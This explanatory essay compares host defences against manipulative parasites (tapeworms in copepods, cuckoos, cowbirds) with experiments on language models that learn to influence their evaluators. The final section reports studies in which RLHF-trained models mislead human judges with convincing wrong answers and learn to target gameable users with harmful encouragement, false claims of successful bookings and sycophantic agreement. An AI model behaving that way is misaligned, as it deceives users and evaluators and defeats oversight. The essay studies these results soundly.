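Hafer-Hahmann used the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* and its copepod host to test how readily a host can evolve resistance. As the worm matures, it switches from reducing the copepod's activity to increasing it, and a copepod that resisted the switch would be more likely to survive.

She exposed 463 copepods to one worm larva each, and 159 became infected. Using the same kind of falling plate as in the work on copepods with two parasites, she recorded how much of the 90 seconds after a drop each animal spent moving. She did this on three days before the worm could infect a fish and on three days afterwards. The manipulation score was

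score = average activity with a mature worm − average activity with a young worm

A high score meant the copepod's behaviour changed a lot as the worm matured. She calculated the same difference for uninfected copepods, for comparison.

Hafer-Hahmann divided the infected copepods into three populations and started three breeding lines from each. A random quarter of the copepods supplied the control line. Of the rest, the third with the highest scores supplied the susceptible line and the third with the lowest scores supplied the resistant line, up to ten animals per line. She bred three more generations, selecting in the same way. The worms couldn't evolve in response because they always came from the same three laboratory families, whose eggs she kept in a fridge. The table gives the number of copepods infected out of those exposed.

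| Line | First generation bred | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 of 98 | 31 of 72 | 77 of 216 |
| Susceptible | 126 of 261 | 104 of 216 | 75 of 195 |
| Resistant | 162 of 265 | 95 of 216 | 88 of 219 |

She tested and selected only males, because females are too large and opaque to check for worms. The males mated with untested females from the same line, so selection acted on only half of the parents in each generation, which would have slowed any evolution.

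Selection changed the scores. Manipulation was stronger in the susceptible lines than in the resistant ones (p = 0.019), and the control lines fell in between, not significantly different from either. However, the two measurements behind the score cast doubt on whether this difference reflects the evolution of resistance.

If the susceptible copepods had become more sensitive to the worm, they should have been less active than the others when carrying a young worm and more active when carrying a mature one. Instead they tended to be more active throughout, and the effect of selection on activity did not clearly depend on infection. Selection seems to have changed the copepods' general level of activity rather than their sensitivity to the worm.

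As an invented example of how this could change the score, suppose a lively copepod normally moves 50% of the time and a calm one 40%, and a young worm reduces both to 10%. If both return to their normal activity once the worm matures, the lively copepod scores 40 points and the calm one 30. The calm copepod appears more resistant, even though the worm suppressed activity to the same level in both and then stopped. Hafer-Hahmann had used a difference between two measurements partly to avoid selecting for general activity. This didn't work because young worms suppressed activity to a similar level whatever the copepod's baseline, while mature worms were less effective at raising it.

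Baseline activity may not explain the whole difference. In the last generation, uninfected copepods from the susceptible and resistant lines were about equally active, while those with mature worms still differed clearly. Hafer-Hahmann thinks real resistance or susceptibility might evolve given more time. But the last generation included only 32 to 34 uninfected copepods per line, too few to rule out a modest difference in baseline activity. By then the infected resistant copepods were also no less active than the infected controls, so the remaining difference came mainly from the susceptible lines.

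The copepods did not become better at fighting the infection itself. Worms infected the three lines about equally often and developed and grew about equally well in each. In Read and Braithwaite's terms, selection had adjusted the behaviour without removing the parasite. Hafer-Hahmann also exposed some copepods in the last generation to worms from a different family and found that the change wasn't specific to one family of worms.

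A calmer baseline might still be useful in a lake, because a fish presumably responds to how much a copepod moves and not to why. But it could be a disadvantage to an uninfected copepod. Since the tapeworm usually infects few copepods in nature, selection there may do little to favour a calmer baseline.

### Breeding the worm to manipulate

In *Experimental evolution of parasitic host manipulation* (2019), Hafer-Hahmann selected the tapeworm, rather than the host, for or against manipulation over three generations. *Evolutionary nightmare* (Schnydrig, 2019) describes how Hafer-Hahmann grouped worms by the activity of their copepods, bred them, and fed the offspring to new copepods. The difference between the groups grew with each generation.

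The result shows that these worms differed genetically in how strongly they affected their hosts, which tests with predators can't show. The copepod's behaviour is therefore partly the worm's extended phenotype. The experiment did not identify the mechanism, so the worms may influence behaviour through some general trait, such as how they develop.

Hafer-Hahmann found no obvious disadvantage to the worm from manipulating its host more strongly. The mathematical models generally assume one, and Del Giudice's second class of countermeasure works by increasing it. A disadvantage could have been too small to detect, or could appear only later in the worm's life or under harsher conditions. But if manipulating a copepod takes few resources, the worm's effort may depend mostly on how much it is able to change the host's behaviour, and less on the resources it can spare.

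The two experiments suggest that the worm can change its manipulation faster than the copepod can evolve resistance. I would be cautious about extending this to other parasites. The experiments involved one pair of species and a few generations in the laboratory, and selecting only male copepods put the host at a disadvantage. They also tested each side separately, so they do not show what would happen if both could evolve at once.

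### Hosts that have met the parasite before

Wild populations have had far longer than three generations to evolve. *Variation between populations and local adaptation in acanthocephalan-induced parasite manipulation* (Franceschi, Cornet and colleagues, 2010) compared six populations of a thorny-headed worm, *Pomphorhynchus laevis*, and its gammarid host, using laboratory infections. All the host populations that naturally carried the worm were less sensitive to manipulation than a population that had never been exposed to it.

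This is what we would expect if exposure to the worm had led to resistance. Because the infections were controlled, differences in which gammarids pick up worms can't explain the result. But the comparison included only one naive population, which may have differed from the others for some unrelated reason, such as its food or its usual predators. Testing several naive populations would make the case much stronger.

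They also checked for local adaptation, in which worms do better in hosts from their own area. They found no such pattern for manipulation, though worms from some places manipulated more strongly than worms from others. The hosts' resistance therefore looks general rather than specific to local worms.

Copepod populations also differ slightly. In an earlier study that Hafer-Hahmann summarises, the copepod's origin influenced how much a young tapeworm suppressed its activity, while the worm's origin influenced how much a mature tapeworm raised it. In her selection experiment, she found nearly the reverse, with the copepod lines differing most once the worm was mature. She suggests that resistance to suppression may vary between populations but hardly at all within one, which would give laboratory selection little variation to act on.

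Evidence from other species is scattered. One virus makes a parasitic wasp lay eggs in hosts that already contain another wasp's young, which helps the virus spread but wastes the wasp's eggs. Wasps differ genetically in how well they resist the manipulation. A plant virus alters the behaviour of the whiteflies that carry it, and the plant's defences seem to offset part of the change.

The predator that becomes the parasite's next host may also evolve defences. In *Winning the arms race*, Sheath, Dick and colleagues (2018) measured fish's consumption of infected and uninfected prey, and report that a shared evolutionary history with the parasite reduced the fish's risk of infection. If predators learn or evolve to avoid manipulated prey, making the prey conspicuous could eventually stop helping the parasite.

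### Limiting the damage

A host could benefit from resisting manipulation only partly, if that delays its death long enough for it to reproduce again. A cricket with a hairworm, for instance, might delay entering the water by a few nights and mate in the meantime. The worm would still reach water eventually, so partial resistance is one form of the compromise that theory allows.

The host could also evolve a trait that reduces the harm from manipulation without reducing the manipulation itself. Jensen and colleagues note that hosts may reproduce earlier when a parasite is likely to spoil their chances of reproducing later. An infected animal that had already laid its eggs would lose less when a predator caught it, even if the parasite made it just as easy to catch.

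These two defences should affect the parasite differently. Delaying the hairworm's exit exposes it to the risk that the cricket dies first, so selection would favour worms that can shorten the delay. Early reproduction by the host might not harm the parasite unless it uses energy the parasite needs. If it does no harm, de Roode and Lefèvre's account of tolerance applies, and selection for a response in the parasite would be weak. A stable compromise therefore seems more likely where the host avoids the harm from manipulation than where it obstructs the parasite.

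Direct evidence for either defence is scarce, partly because incomplete manipulation is hard to interpret. The host may be resisting, the parasite may be weak, or full manipulation may never have benefited the parasite. Franceschi and colleagues infected exposed and naive hosts with the same worms, a method that can distinguish host resistance from worm weakness. To show that partial resistance benefits the host, researchers would also have to follow the infected animals and count their offspring.

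## Field experiments on cuckoos, cowbirds and their hosts

Biologists know far more about the defences of birds that raise other birds' young. A cuckoo influences its foster parents only through what they see and hear, so defences that block a parasite's chemicals inside the nervous system don't help. The host has to judge whether an egg or a chick is its own, and it can mistakenly reject its own or accept a cuckoo's. Researchers can imitate a cuckoo's signals with a painted egg or a loudspeaker, which is much easier than imitating a worm's unknown chemical.

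*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the common cuckoo parasitizes a nest. The female visits in the afternoon, while the host is still laying its clutch. She removes one egg and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. Her egg hatches first, and the blind, naked chick pushes everything else out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks and raise none of their own young from that nest.

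### Model eggs in reed warblers' nests

Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke put model cuckoo eggs in the nests of reed warblers, which are small wetland songbirds. The warblers were more likely to reject eggs that looked unlike their own. They rejected good copies more often if the eggs appeared at dawn or if a stuffed cuckoo had been sitting on the nest, and they rejected every copy that appeared before they had started laying. Real cuckoos avoid all of these mistakes, which suggests that the hosts' behaviour has shaped how cuckoos lay.

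The hosts seem to have evolved in response to cuckoos as well. Birds that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs. Most European hosts do reject them, and the cuckoos that specialise on these hosts lay fairly good copies of their eggs. Dunnocks, however, accept any egg, and their cuckoos lay spotted brown eggs among the dunnock's plain blue ones.

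Laying an egg that closely matches the host's could also protect it from other cuckoos. Only one cuckoo chick can survive in a nest, so a second female would gain by removing the first one's egg, if she could recognise it. Davies thinks rejection by hosts matters more, at least for reed warblers. A second cuckoo visited 14% of the parasitised nests he studied, while the warblers rejected 69% of badly matched eggs. But in Australia, the hosts that researchers tested did not reject odd eggs, and one of the local cuckoos still lays close copies. An egg that seems designed to fool the host may therefore have evolved to fool other cuckoos, although nobody had yet shown that these cuckoos choose which egg to remove.

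### Egg signatures and forgeries

Hosts can also make their own eggs harder to copy. Many have egg signatures, patterns that vary between females but stay much the same within one female's clutch. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (2021) explains why both consistency and variation should help. If a female's eggs are all alike, a foreign egg has to match them closely to go unnoticed. If females' eggs differ, a parasite's egg can match those of only a few females. The hosts in that study had increased either the consistency within clutches or the differences between them.

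Signatures can work even against perfect copies. Suppose a host species has ten equally common egg patterns, and cuckoos copy all ten perfectly but choose nests at random. Nine out of ten cuckoo eggs will be laid in a clutch with a different pattern. *When perfection isn't enough* (2023) makes this argument about the African cuckoo and its host, the fork-tailed drongo. As a group, the cuckoo's eggs are extremely good copies of the drongo's, but the drongo's signatures still protect it well.

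Other parasitic eggs match the host's less closely. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compared the eggs of the cuckoo finch, an African brood parasite, with those of two of its hosts. In tawny-flanked prinia nests, the parasite's eggs had markings that were larger and more concentrated at one end than those on the host's eggs. In red-faced cisticola nests, the parasite's markings were smaller and more evenly spread than the host's. A fixed rule such as "reject eggs with large markings" would therefore help prinias but not cisticolas.

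A parasite's egg mimicry can also go out of date. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (2023) used photographs of 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid in Zambia between 1970 and 2020. The cuckoo finch's eggs evolved rapidly, but the mimicry stayed imperfect because the prinia's eggs kept changing too. This is unusually direct evidence of an arms race, but the record is thin for some decades because most of the older eggs came from the 1980s.

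How egg signatures vary within a population may also matter. To the human eye, the eggs of zitting cisticolas fall into six distinct types, whereas prinia eggs vary continuously. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (2026) combined egg-swapping experiments with models and found that distinct types can reduce hosts' mistakes, presumably because fewer eggs are borderline.

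### When rejecting an egg pays

A host that rejects suspicious eggs will sometimes throw out its own, so rejection may not pay if parasites are rare. The following formula illustrates this:

net gain from rejecting = p × d × B − (1 − p) × f × C

Here p is the share of nests with a parasite's egg, and d is the share of those nests in which the host detects and removes it, saving B of its own eggs. In a share f of the other nests, the host raises a false alarm and loses C of its own eggs. With the invented values d = 0.7, f = 0.05, B = 3 and C = 1, rejecting eggs saves 63 host eggs per 1,000 nests and loses about 49 when p = 0.03, so hosts gain overall, but it saves 42 and loses 49 when p = 0.02, a net loss.

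Rejecting eggs breaks even when about 2.3% of nests are parasitized. Even at 3%, only 21 of about 70 rejections would be correct, but rejecting would still benefit the host because a correct rejection saves three eggs and a false alarm loses one. Detecting every parasite's egg would lower the break-even rate to 1.6%, while halving the false alarms instead would lower it to 1.2%.

Real reed warblers make many more mistakes when the cuckoo's egg is a good copy. According to Davies, 30% of their rejections remove the wrong egg. When they correctly remove a cuckoo's egg, they also break half an egg of their own on average, which leaves 2.5 of the original three. When they mistakenly reject an egg from a nest without a cuckoo's egg, they lose 1.2 eggs. In the formula, d × B is therefore 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, and f × C is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Rejecting eggs benefits them only if cuckoos lay in more than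 about 17% of nests. Davies, who rounds intermediate values, gets 19%.

Across Britain, cuckoos lay in about 6% of reed warbler nests, so a warbler usually does better to accept an egg that closely resembles its own. This calculation assumes that warblers mistakenly reject their own eggs as often in nests without a cuckoo's egg as in nests with one. The error rate in nests without one would be worth measuring, because it strongly affects how common parasitism must be before rejection becomes the better choice.

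The threshold also suggests that warblers should change their behaviour when the risk changes, and they do. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, repeated the model-egg experiments at Wicken Fen in England as cuckoos became scarce. Cuckoos laid in 24% of the warblers' nests in 1985 and in 1% in 2012. The table shows how many model eggs the warblers rejected.

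| Years | Good copy | Good copy, after seeing a model cuckoo | Clearly different egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 1 of 25 | 9 of 23 | 31 of 42 |
| 1997 | 6 of 39 | 5 of 30 | 32 of 126 |
| 2012 | 3 of 26 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 59 |

Fewer warblers mobbed model cuckoos too, but they responded as before to models of jays and sparrowhawks, which are predators, so they had not become less aggressive in general. Davies calculates that the decline up to 1997 was too fast for genetic change, so individual birds probably adjust to signs of risk, such as seeing cuckoos nearby. The birds may still be able to recognise a foreign egg. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, point out that hosts may accept an egg they have recognised as foreign if the risk of parasitism is low or if removing it is likely to damage their own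 eggs.

A host that relies on seeing the parasite can also be deceived by the parasite's appearance. Common cuckoos look like hawks, so a warbler takes a risk by coming close enough to check. *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* (2015) reports that female cuckoo finches resemble harmless weaver birds. Prinias, which the finches parasitize, have responded with general defences instead of ones aimed only at the parasite.

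### One chick that sounds like a brood

A common cuckoo chick grows up alone, so it has to get as much food with one open mouth as a whole brood would with several. To test how it does this, Davies and colleagues gave reed warblers a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same weight. The warblers brought it less food than they brought a cuckoo, so size alone did not explain how much a cuckoo gets. When the researchers played a cuckoo's begging calls from a loudspeaker beside the chick, the warblers fed it as much as they fed a cuckoo. A recording of a brood of reed warbler chicks had the same effect.

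The call changed the host's behaviour without the parasite present, as wasp venom did when researchers injected it into unstung cockroaches. The call may work because warblers seem to judge how much food to bring by what they see and hear, and the cuckoo's very rapid call makes up for its single mouth.

The call exaggerates the number of chicks, but it may not exaggerate how much food the cuckoo needs. The chick grows to six times its foster parents' weight, and they bring it about as much food as they would bring an average brood of their own. They can work harder for a short time if researchers add chicks to a brood. Davies suggests that a cuckoo might not gain by making them work harder, because it depends on them for weeks and they may not be able to sustain the effort.

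Diederik cuckoo chicks in South Africa reportedly make different calls in the nests of different hosts. The calls might be inherited, or each chick might learn which ones bring the most food. If chicks learn them, the host's responses would train the parasite, much as an evaluator's approval trains a language model.

### Why hosts reject eggs but feed the chick

Hosts that inspect their eggs carefully will still feed an enormous cuckoo chick. Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, argues that learning to recognise chicks could leave hosts worse off. Birds learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch. If that clutch contains a cuckoo's egg, the bird learns to accept it as well as its own. But by the time the bird could learn what chicks look like, a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest. A bird that learned from this first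 brood would accept only cuckoo chicks and would reject its own from then on.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a bird nests twice, with a 20% chance of a cuckoo each time, and can still raise half a brood that season if it abandons a cuckoo chick. A bird that accepts every chick raises 1.6 broods on average. A bird that learns from its first brood which chicks to accept has a 16% chance of learning correctly and then meeting a cuckoo, which gains it half a brood. It also has a 16% chance of learning from a cuckoo and then rejecting its own chicks, which loses it a whole brood. On average it raises 1.52 broods.

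These two chances are equal however common cuckoos are, so in this version learning is worse unless a bird that abandons a cuckoo chick can go on to raise a full brood. Lotem notes that, as the argument predicts, hosts recognise foreign chicks mostly in species where the parasite grows up alongside the host's own young. In those nests, a bird whose first brood includes a parasite also sees its own chicks.

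But some hosts reject chicks that grow up alone. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, studied superb fairy-wrens in Australia. The fairy-wrens rarely detect the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which specialises on them, but they abandoned 40% of the nests with one of its chicks. They abandoned every nest with a chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses fairy-wrens only occasionally, and they never abandoned their own broods.

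According to Innovations Report's *Getting their own back on cuckoos*, fairy-wrens recognise the cuckoo partly because it is alone in the nest and partly because its begging call is odd. A bird that uses the first clue doesn't need to have learned what its own chicks look like, so it may avoid the problem Lotem describes. By the time the cuckoo is alone, the host has already lost its brood, but rejecting the cuckoo saves it weeks of feeding and lets it nest again.

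Langmore and colleagues think this rejection has led bronze-cuckoo chicks to evolve a resemblance to the host's young. The specialist's greater success fits that explanation, but other differences between the two cuckoo species could also account for it.

### Why the deceived side can fall behind

Some hosts may accept parasites because they haven't evolved a defence yet. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs proposed the life-dinner principle, which predicts that the side with less to lose should fall behind in an arms race because selection acts on it less strongly. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, whereas the fox only misses a meal, so rabbits should evolve to be better at escaping than foxes are at catching them.

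In brood parasitism, the parasite usually has more to lose. If a host rejects a cuckoo egg, the young cuckoo dies, while a host that raises a cuckoo loses one brood and may breed again. Frozen Evolution's textbook page *Life-dinner principle* applies the same reasoning to parasites in general, because losing usually kills the parasite but only reduces the host's fitness.

Under the rare-enemy principle, a common species will evolve little in response to an enemy that most of its members never meet. Every cuckoo alive today descends from cuckoos that all fooled a host, whereas many of a reed warbler's ancestors never had a cuckoo in the nest and were selected by food, weather and other enemies.

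McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested the two principles against each other with mathematical models. In the first model, selection is stronger on prey than on predators only if

b < (a × p)² × (predators / prey) × (m / n)

Here b measures how much failed hunts raise a predator's risk of death, a is how often each predator attacks, and p is now the share of attacks that succeed. m and n are the rates at which predators and prey die from other causes. If the ratio of prey to predators rises tenfold, the limit on b falls to a tenth of its value. The rare-enemy principle can therefore easily outweigh the life-dinner principle, and prey don't generally come out ahead in the models.

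The principles conflict for predators and prey because predators are rarer but lose less from a single failure. Both principles favour the cuckoo, which is rarer than its host and has more to lose. This makes it less surprising that a host can fall behind. However, McLean and colleagues modelled predators, and a model of brood parasites might give a different answer.

The best evidence that some hosts lag behind their parasites in adapting comes from cowbirds, brood parasites that spread through North America over the past two centuries as settlers cleared forests. Davies describes a comparison between old hosts, which live in grassland and scrub, and new hosts, forest birds that met cowbirds only recently. The old hosts reject more cowbird eggs. Among the old hosts, the species that lose most from a cowbird chick also reject eggs most often, while the new hosts show no such pattern. Both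 differences are what we would expect if the new hosts have not had enough time to adapt.

Accepting a parasite's egg can also be a host's best option. Some birds have bills too small to remove a thick-shelled cowbird egg, so they must abandon the nest or raise a cowbird with their own young. In addition, as more hosts reject eggs, parasites can become rarer until rejection no longer benefits hosts, leaving a mixture of accepters and rejecters. Davies concludes that both explanations apply, but to different hosts.

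### Retaliation by cowbirds

Parasites might also punish hosts that reject their eggs. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that cuckoos destroy the nests of such hosts, an idea that became known as the mafia hypothesis. Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested this on brown-headed cowbirds and one of their hosts, the prothonotary warbler, which accepts cowbird eggs and nests in holes. They mounted nest boxes on greased poles to keep other predators out, and varied the width of the entrance to let cowbirds in or admit only warblers.

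| Treatment | Nests | Share wrecked |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird eggs removed, entrance wide | 46 | 56% |
| Cowbird eggs left, entrance wide | 32 | 6% |
| No cowbird eggs laid, entrance wide | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird eggs removed, entrance then narrowed | 16 | 0% |
| Entrance narrow from the start | 16 | 0% |

Removing the cowbird eggs did not by itself make warblers abandon or damage their clutches, because no nest failed when the researchers also kept cowbirds out. Nothing wrecked the 17 nests that warblers started after cowbirds had stopped laying for the year, either. Hoover and Robinson did not see cowbirds destroy the other nests, but it is hard to think what else could have. Nests from which they removed cowbird eggs produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests where they left the eggs.

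The dispute is mainly about why cowbirds destroy nests. One objection to Zahavi's idea was that destroying a nest can't help a chick that the host has already thrown out. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (2014) argues that the parasite's later chicks can benefit if hosts learn to accept eggs after an attack. But hosts gain from learning this only if many parasites already retaliate.

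Cowbirds may have a more immediate reason to destroy nests: the host may build a new one, giving them another chance to lay. Warblers that lost a nest usually built another, and cowbirds laid in 17 of 20 replacement nests, compared with 36% of other nests from the same period. This strategy, called farming, would explain why cowbirds also wrecked nests where they had never laid.

Hoover and Robinson think that cowbirds both farm and retaliate, because the birds wrecked far more nests after losing an egg. But a cowbird must already have found any nest she laid in, while she may never have found some of the others. Cowbirds that farm by returning to nests they know could therefore produce the same difference without responding to the rejection itself, and the warbler would lose its eggs under either explanation.

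It is also unclear how many parasites behave like this. *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (Lefèvre, Adamo and colleagues, 2009) reports similar evidence from great spotted cuckoos, whose magpie hosts lost more nests if they ejected the cuckoo's egg. In both cases the host can raise some of its own young alongside the parasite. Davies doubts that retaliation could work for common cuckoos, because a host that accepts their egg loses its whole brood anyway. In a model that Lefèvre and colleagues describe, retaliation can work for common cuckoos, but only if hosts that accept an egg are less likely to get another in their next clutch. The cuckoo would also have to remember which nests were which.

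Where people have removed cowbirds to protect other birds, nest predation has fallen in some places but often hasn't changed. Cowbirds may also find nest boxes unusually easy to revisit. Hoover and Robinson manipulated only one nesting attempt by each pair of warblers, so they could compare the number of young that accepters and rejecters raised per nest, but not over a whole season. Because the researchers removed the cowbird eggs themselves, the experiment shows what a warbler would lose by rejecting them, but not that warblers accept them because they fear losing a nest or because of past selection by cowbirds.

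## Training experiments in which AI models learn to influence their evaluators

Researchers can change a language model's reward and measure how often the model then fools its judges. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on cowbirds, which would mean rerunning their evolution with hosts that never rejected their eggs to see whether they would still wreck nests. The two most detailed experiments on language models date from 2024 and used models that were small even then. Work from 2025 and 2026 has challenged one of them, helped explain how sycophancy grows, and reported an accident at Google that tested a related question.

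### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval makes a model's mistakes more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training a language model on a reward model's scores.

The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

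For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was similar to how their human evaluators worked, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

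The researchers then asked 35 people to judge answers to reading questions and 10 students to judge programs, without telling them which came from before training and which from after. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Rise in approval |
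|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 points |

After training, evaluators accepted about 24 percentage points more of the wrong reading answers and 18 points more of the wrong programs, while the model's accuracy barely changed. In the earlier approval calculation, *w* rose and *q* barely changed. In the table's first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

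Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on those written after the model's training, and those doing the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after, so they hadn't become careless. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model's training, which means the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators.

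The trained model still invented evidence, but its inventions were more believable and its arguments had fewer contradictions. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

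Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This comparison matters more than the before-and-after figures because it suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, shaped the influence.

### A challenge to the reading result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the reward model for the reading task was not given the passage, so it could assess whether an argument sounded plausible but could not check it against the text. The language model received only about the first tenth of a typical passage. GPT-4o classified nearly nine in ten of these shortened passages as lacking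 enough information to settle the question.

A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward only by sounding convincing. In a rerun of the original code, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and made up reasons for it.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They tried only the general reward model. Accuracy now rose along with the score, to above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment, which is no better than guessing.

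The missing text probably explains only part of the original result. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the score rose. Something about the original model or instructions had therefore contributed too. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. A model whose accuracy stays flat while its score rises might still be getting more convincing, and only people's judgements of its answers would show that.

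The original team replied that the flaws were part of the design. They said that real raters often can't check a long document in the time they have, and that nobody had rewarded the model for deceiving people. Some rating work does happen under those conditions, but the paper presents its method as standard practice, and a developer would normally try to give a model enough text to answer the question.

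The programming result holds up better. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. They question how strong the incentive is when paid evaluators supply the feedback and the training is sound. On present evidence, the 24-point rise is best read as showing what can happen when a model has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

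### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model is trained on users' ratings. Companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for free, so training on them is tempting. The researchers had a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users. Another copy of the same model played most of these users and rated the replies as a user might. The researchers trained the first model towards highly rated replies and away from badly rated ones, collected new conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

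| Situation | Why a harmful reply could earn a better rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | To say that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky act | Users who try it enjoy it at first and rate later replies higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
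| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of further training and grew more extreme. The same happened with models from another family, Gemma-2, including one about three times as large.

Most people who talk to a chatbot about a drug habit presumably don't want it to encourage the habit, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each conversation included background on the user, which for gameable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others sound advice. It could do this even if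 the background didn't describe gameable users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

An invented example shows why so few gameable users are enough. Suppose that encouraging a habit raises approval from 40% to 90% among gameable users and lowers it from 80% to 10% among everyone else. A model that must treat all users alike gains from encouragement only if more than 58% of them are gameable. A model that can tell them apart can encourage only the gameable users, so it gains however few there are. If 2% of users were gameable, this would raise overall approval from 79.2% to 80.2%. A developer watching the average would see a small improvement and have no reason to suspect its cause.

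Williams and colleagues point out that paid evaluators are harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. It can exploit only weaknesses common among evaluators. With users, it may be able to draw on the whole conversation, and sometimes on a stored memory of earlier ones.

No real people took part in this experiment. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, and they call the set-up for advice on risky acts unrealistic. So the experiment shows what training does if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how many there are. The researchers say the human evaluations by Wen and colleagues make their own results more credible. Micah Carroll, who worked on the user-feedback study, also worked on the critique that has since weakened that support.

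They also expected manipulation to be worse when a model optimises over a long conversation, as the causal diagrams of recommender systems suggest. Harmful behaviour did not increase much in trials of up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that these trials are weak evidence about better methods.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Neither experiment settles why ordinary chatbots are sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper, says the evidence on this is mostly observational. Some kinds of sycophancy get stronger after training on preferences, but it is often unclear whether the reward model, the training method or both are responsible. The paper tries to trace the whole path from people's choices, through a biased reward model, to a language model that agrees too much.

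A simplified calculation shows how the bias can grow along that path. Suppose that answers which agree with the user score *d* points higher than otherwise identical answers which disagree. Let β be the strength of the penalty that stops the language model from changing too much. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(d/β)

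Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The formula that turns scores into choices then gives a *d* of about 0.2. A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 55% of the time afterwards if β is 1, 73% if β is 0.2, and 88% if β is 0.1. When the penalty is weak (small β), training turns the raters' slight preference into a strong habit in the model, because the model does best by nearly always giving the answer that is slightly more likely to win.

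So saying that a company's raters are only slightly biased is a poor defence of them. This also means that the reward model and the training method can't be blamed separately, because the reward model sets *d* and the training method determines how much *d* is magnified.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes forbidding training from increasing agreement with the user's stance. Among the models that obey this rule, training should pick the one closest to what it would otherwise have produced, so that as little as possible is lost. In the example, agreement would stay at 50% while other qualities could still improve. But the rule doesn't reduce sycophancy that existed before training, and the model in the political conversations often agreed with users even before it had any user feedback. The rule might also prevent a model from agreeing more often when users are right.

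Models could learn to sound more confident in the same way. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one full of hedges, so models learn to assert things. The paper bases this argument on how companies collect preferences and reports no experiment of its own.

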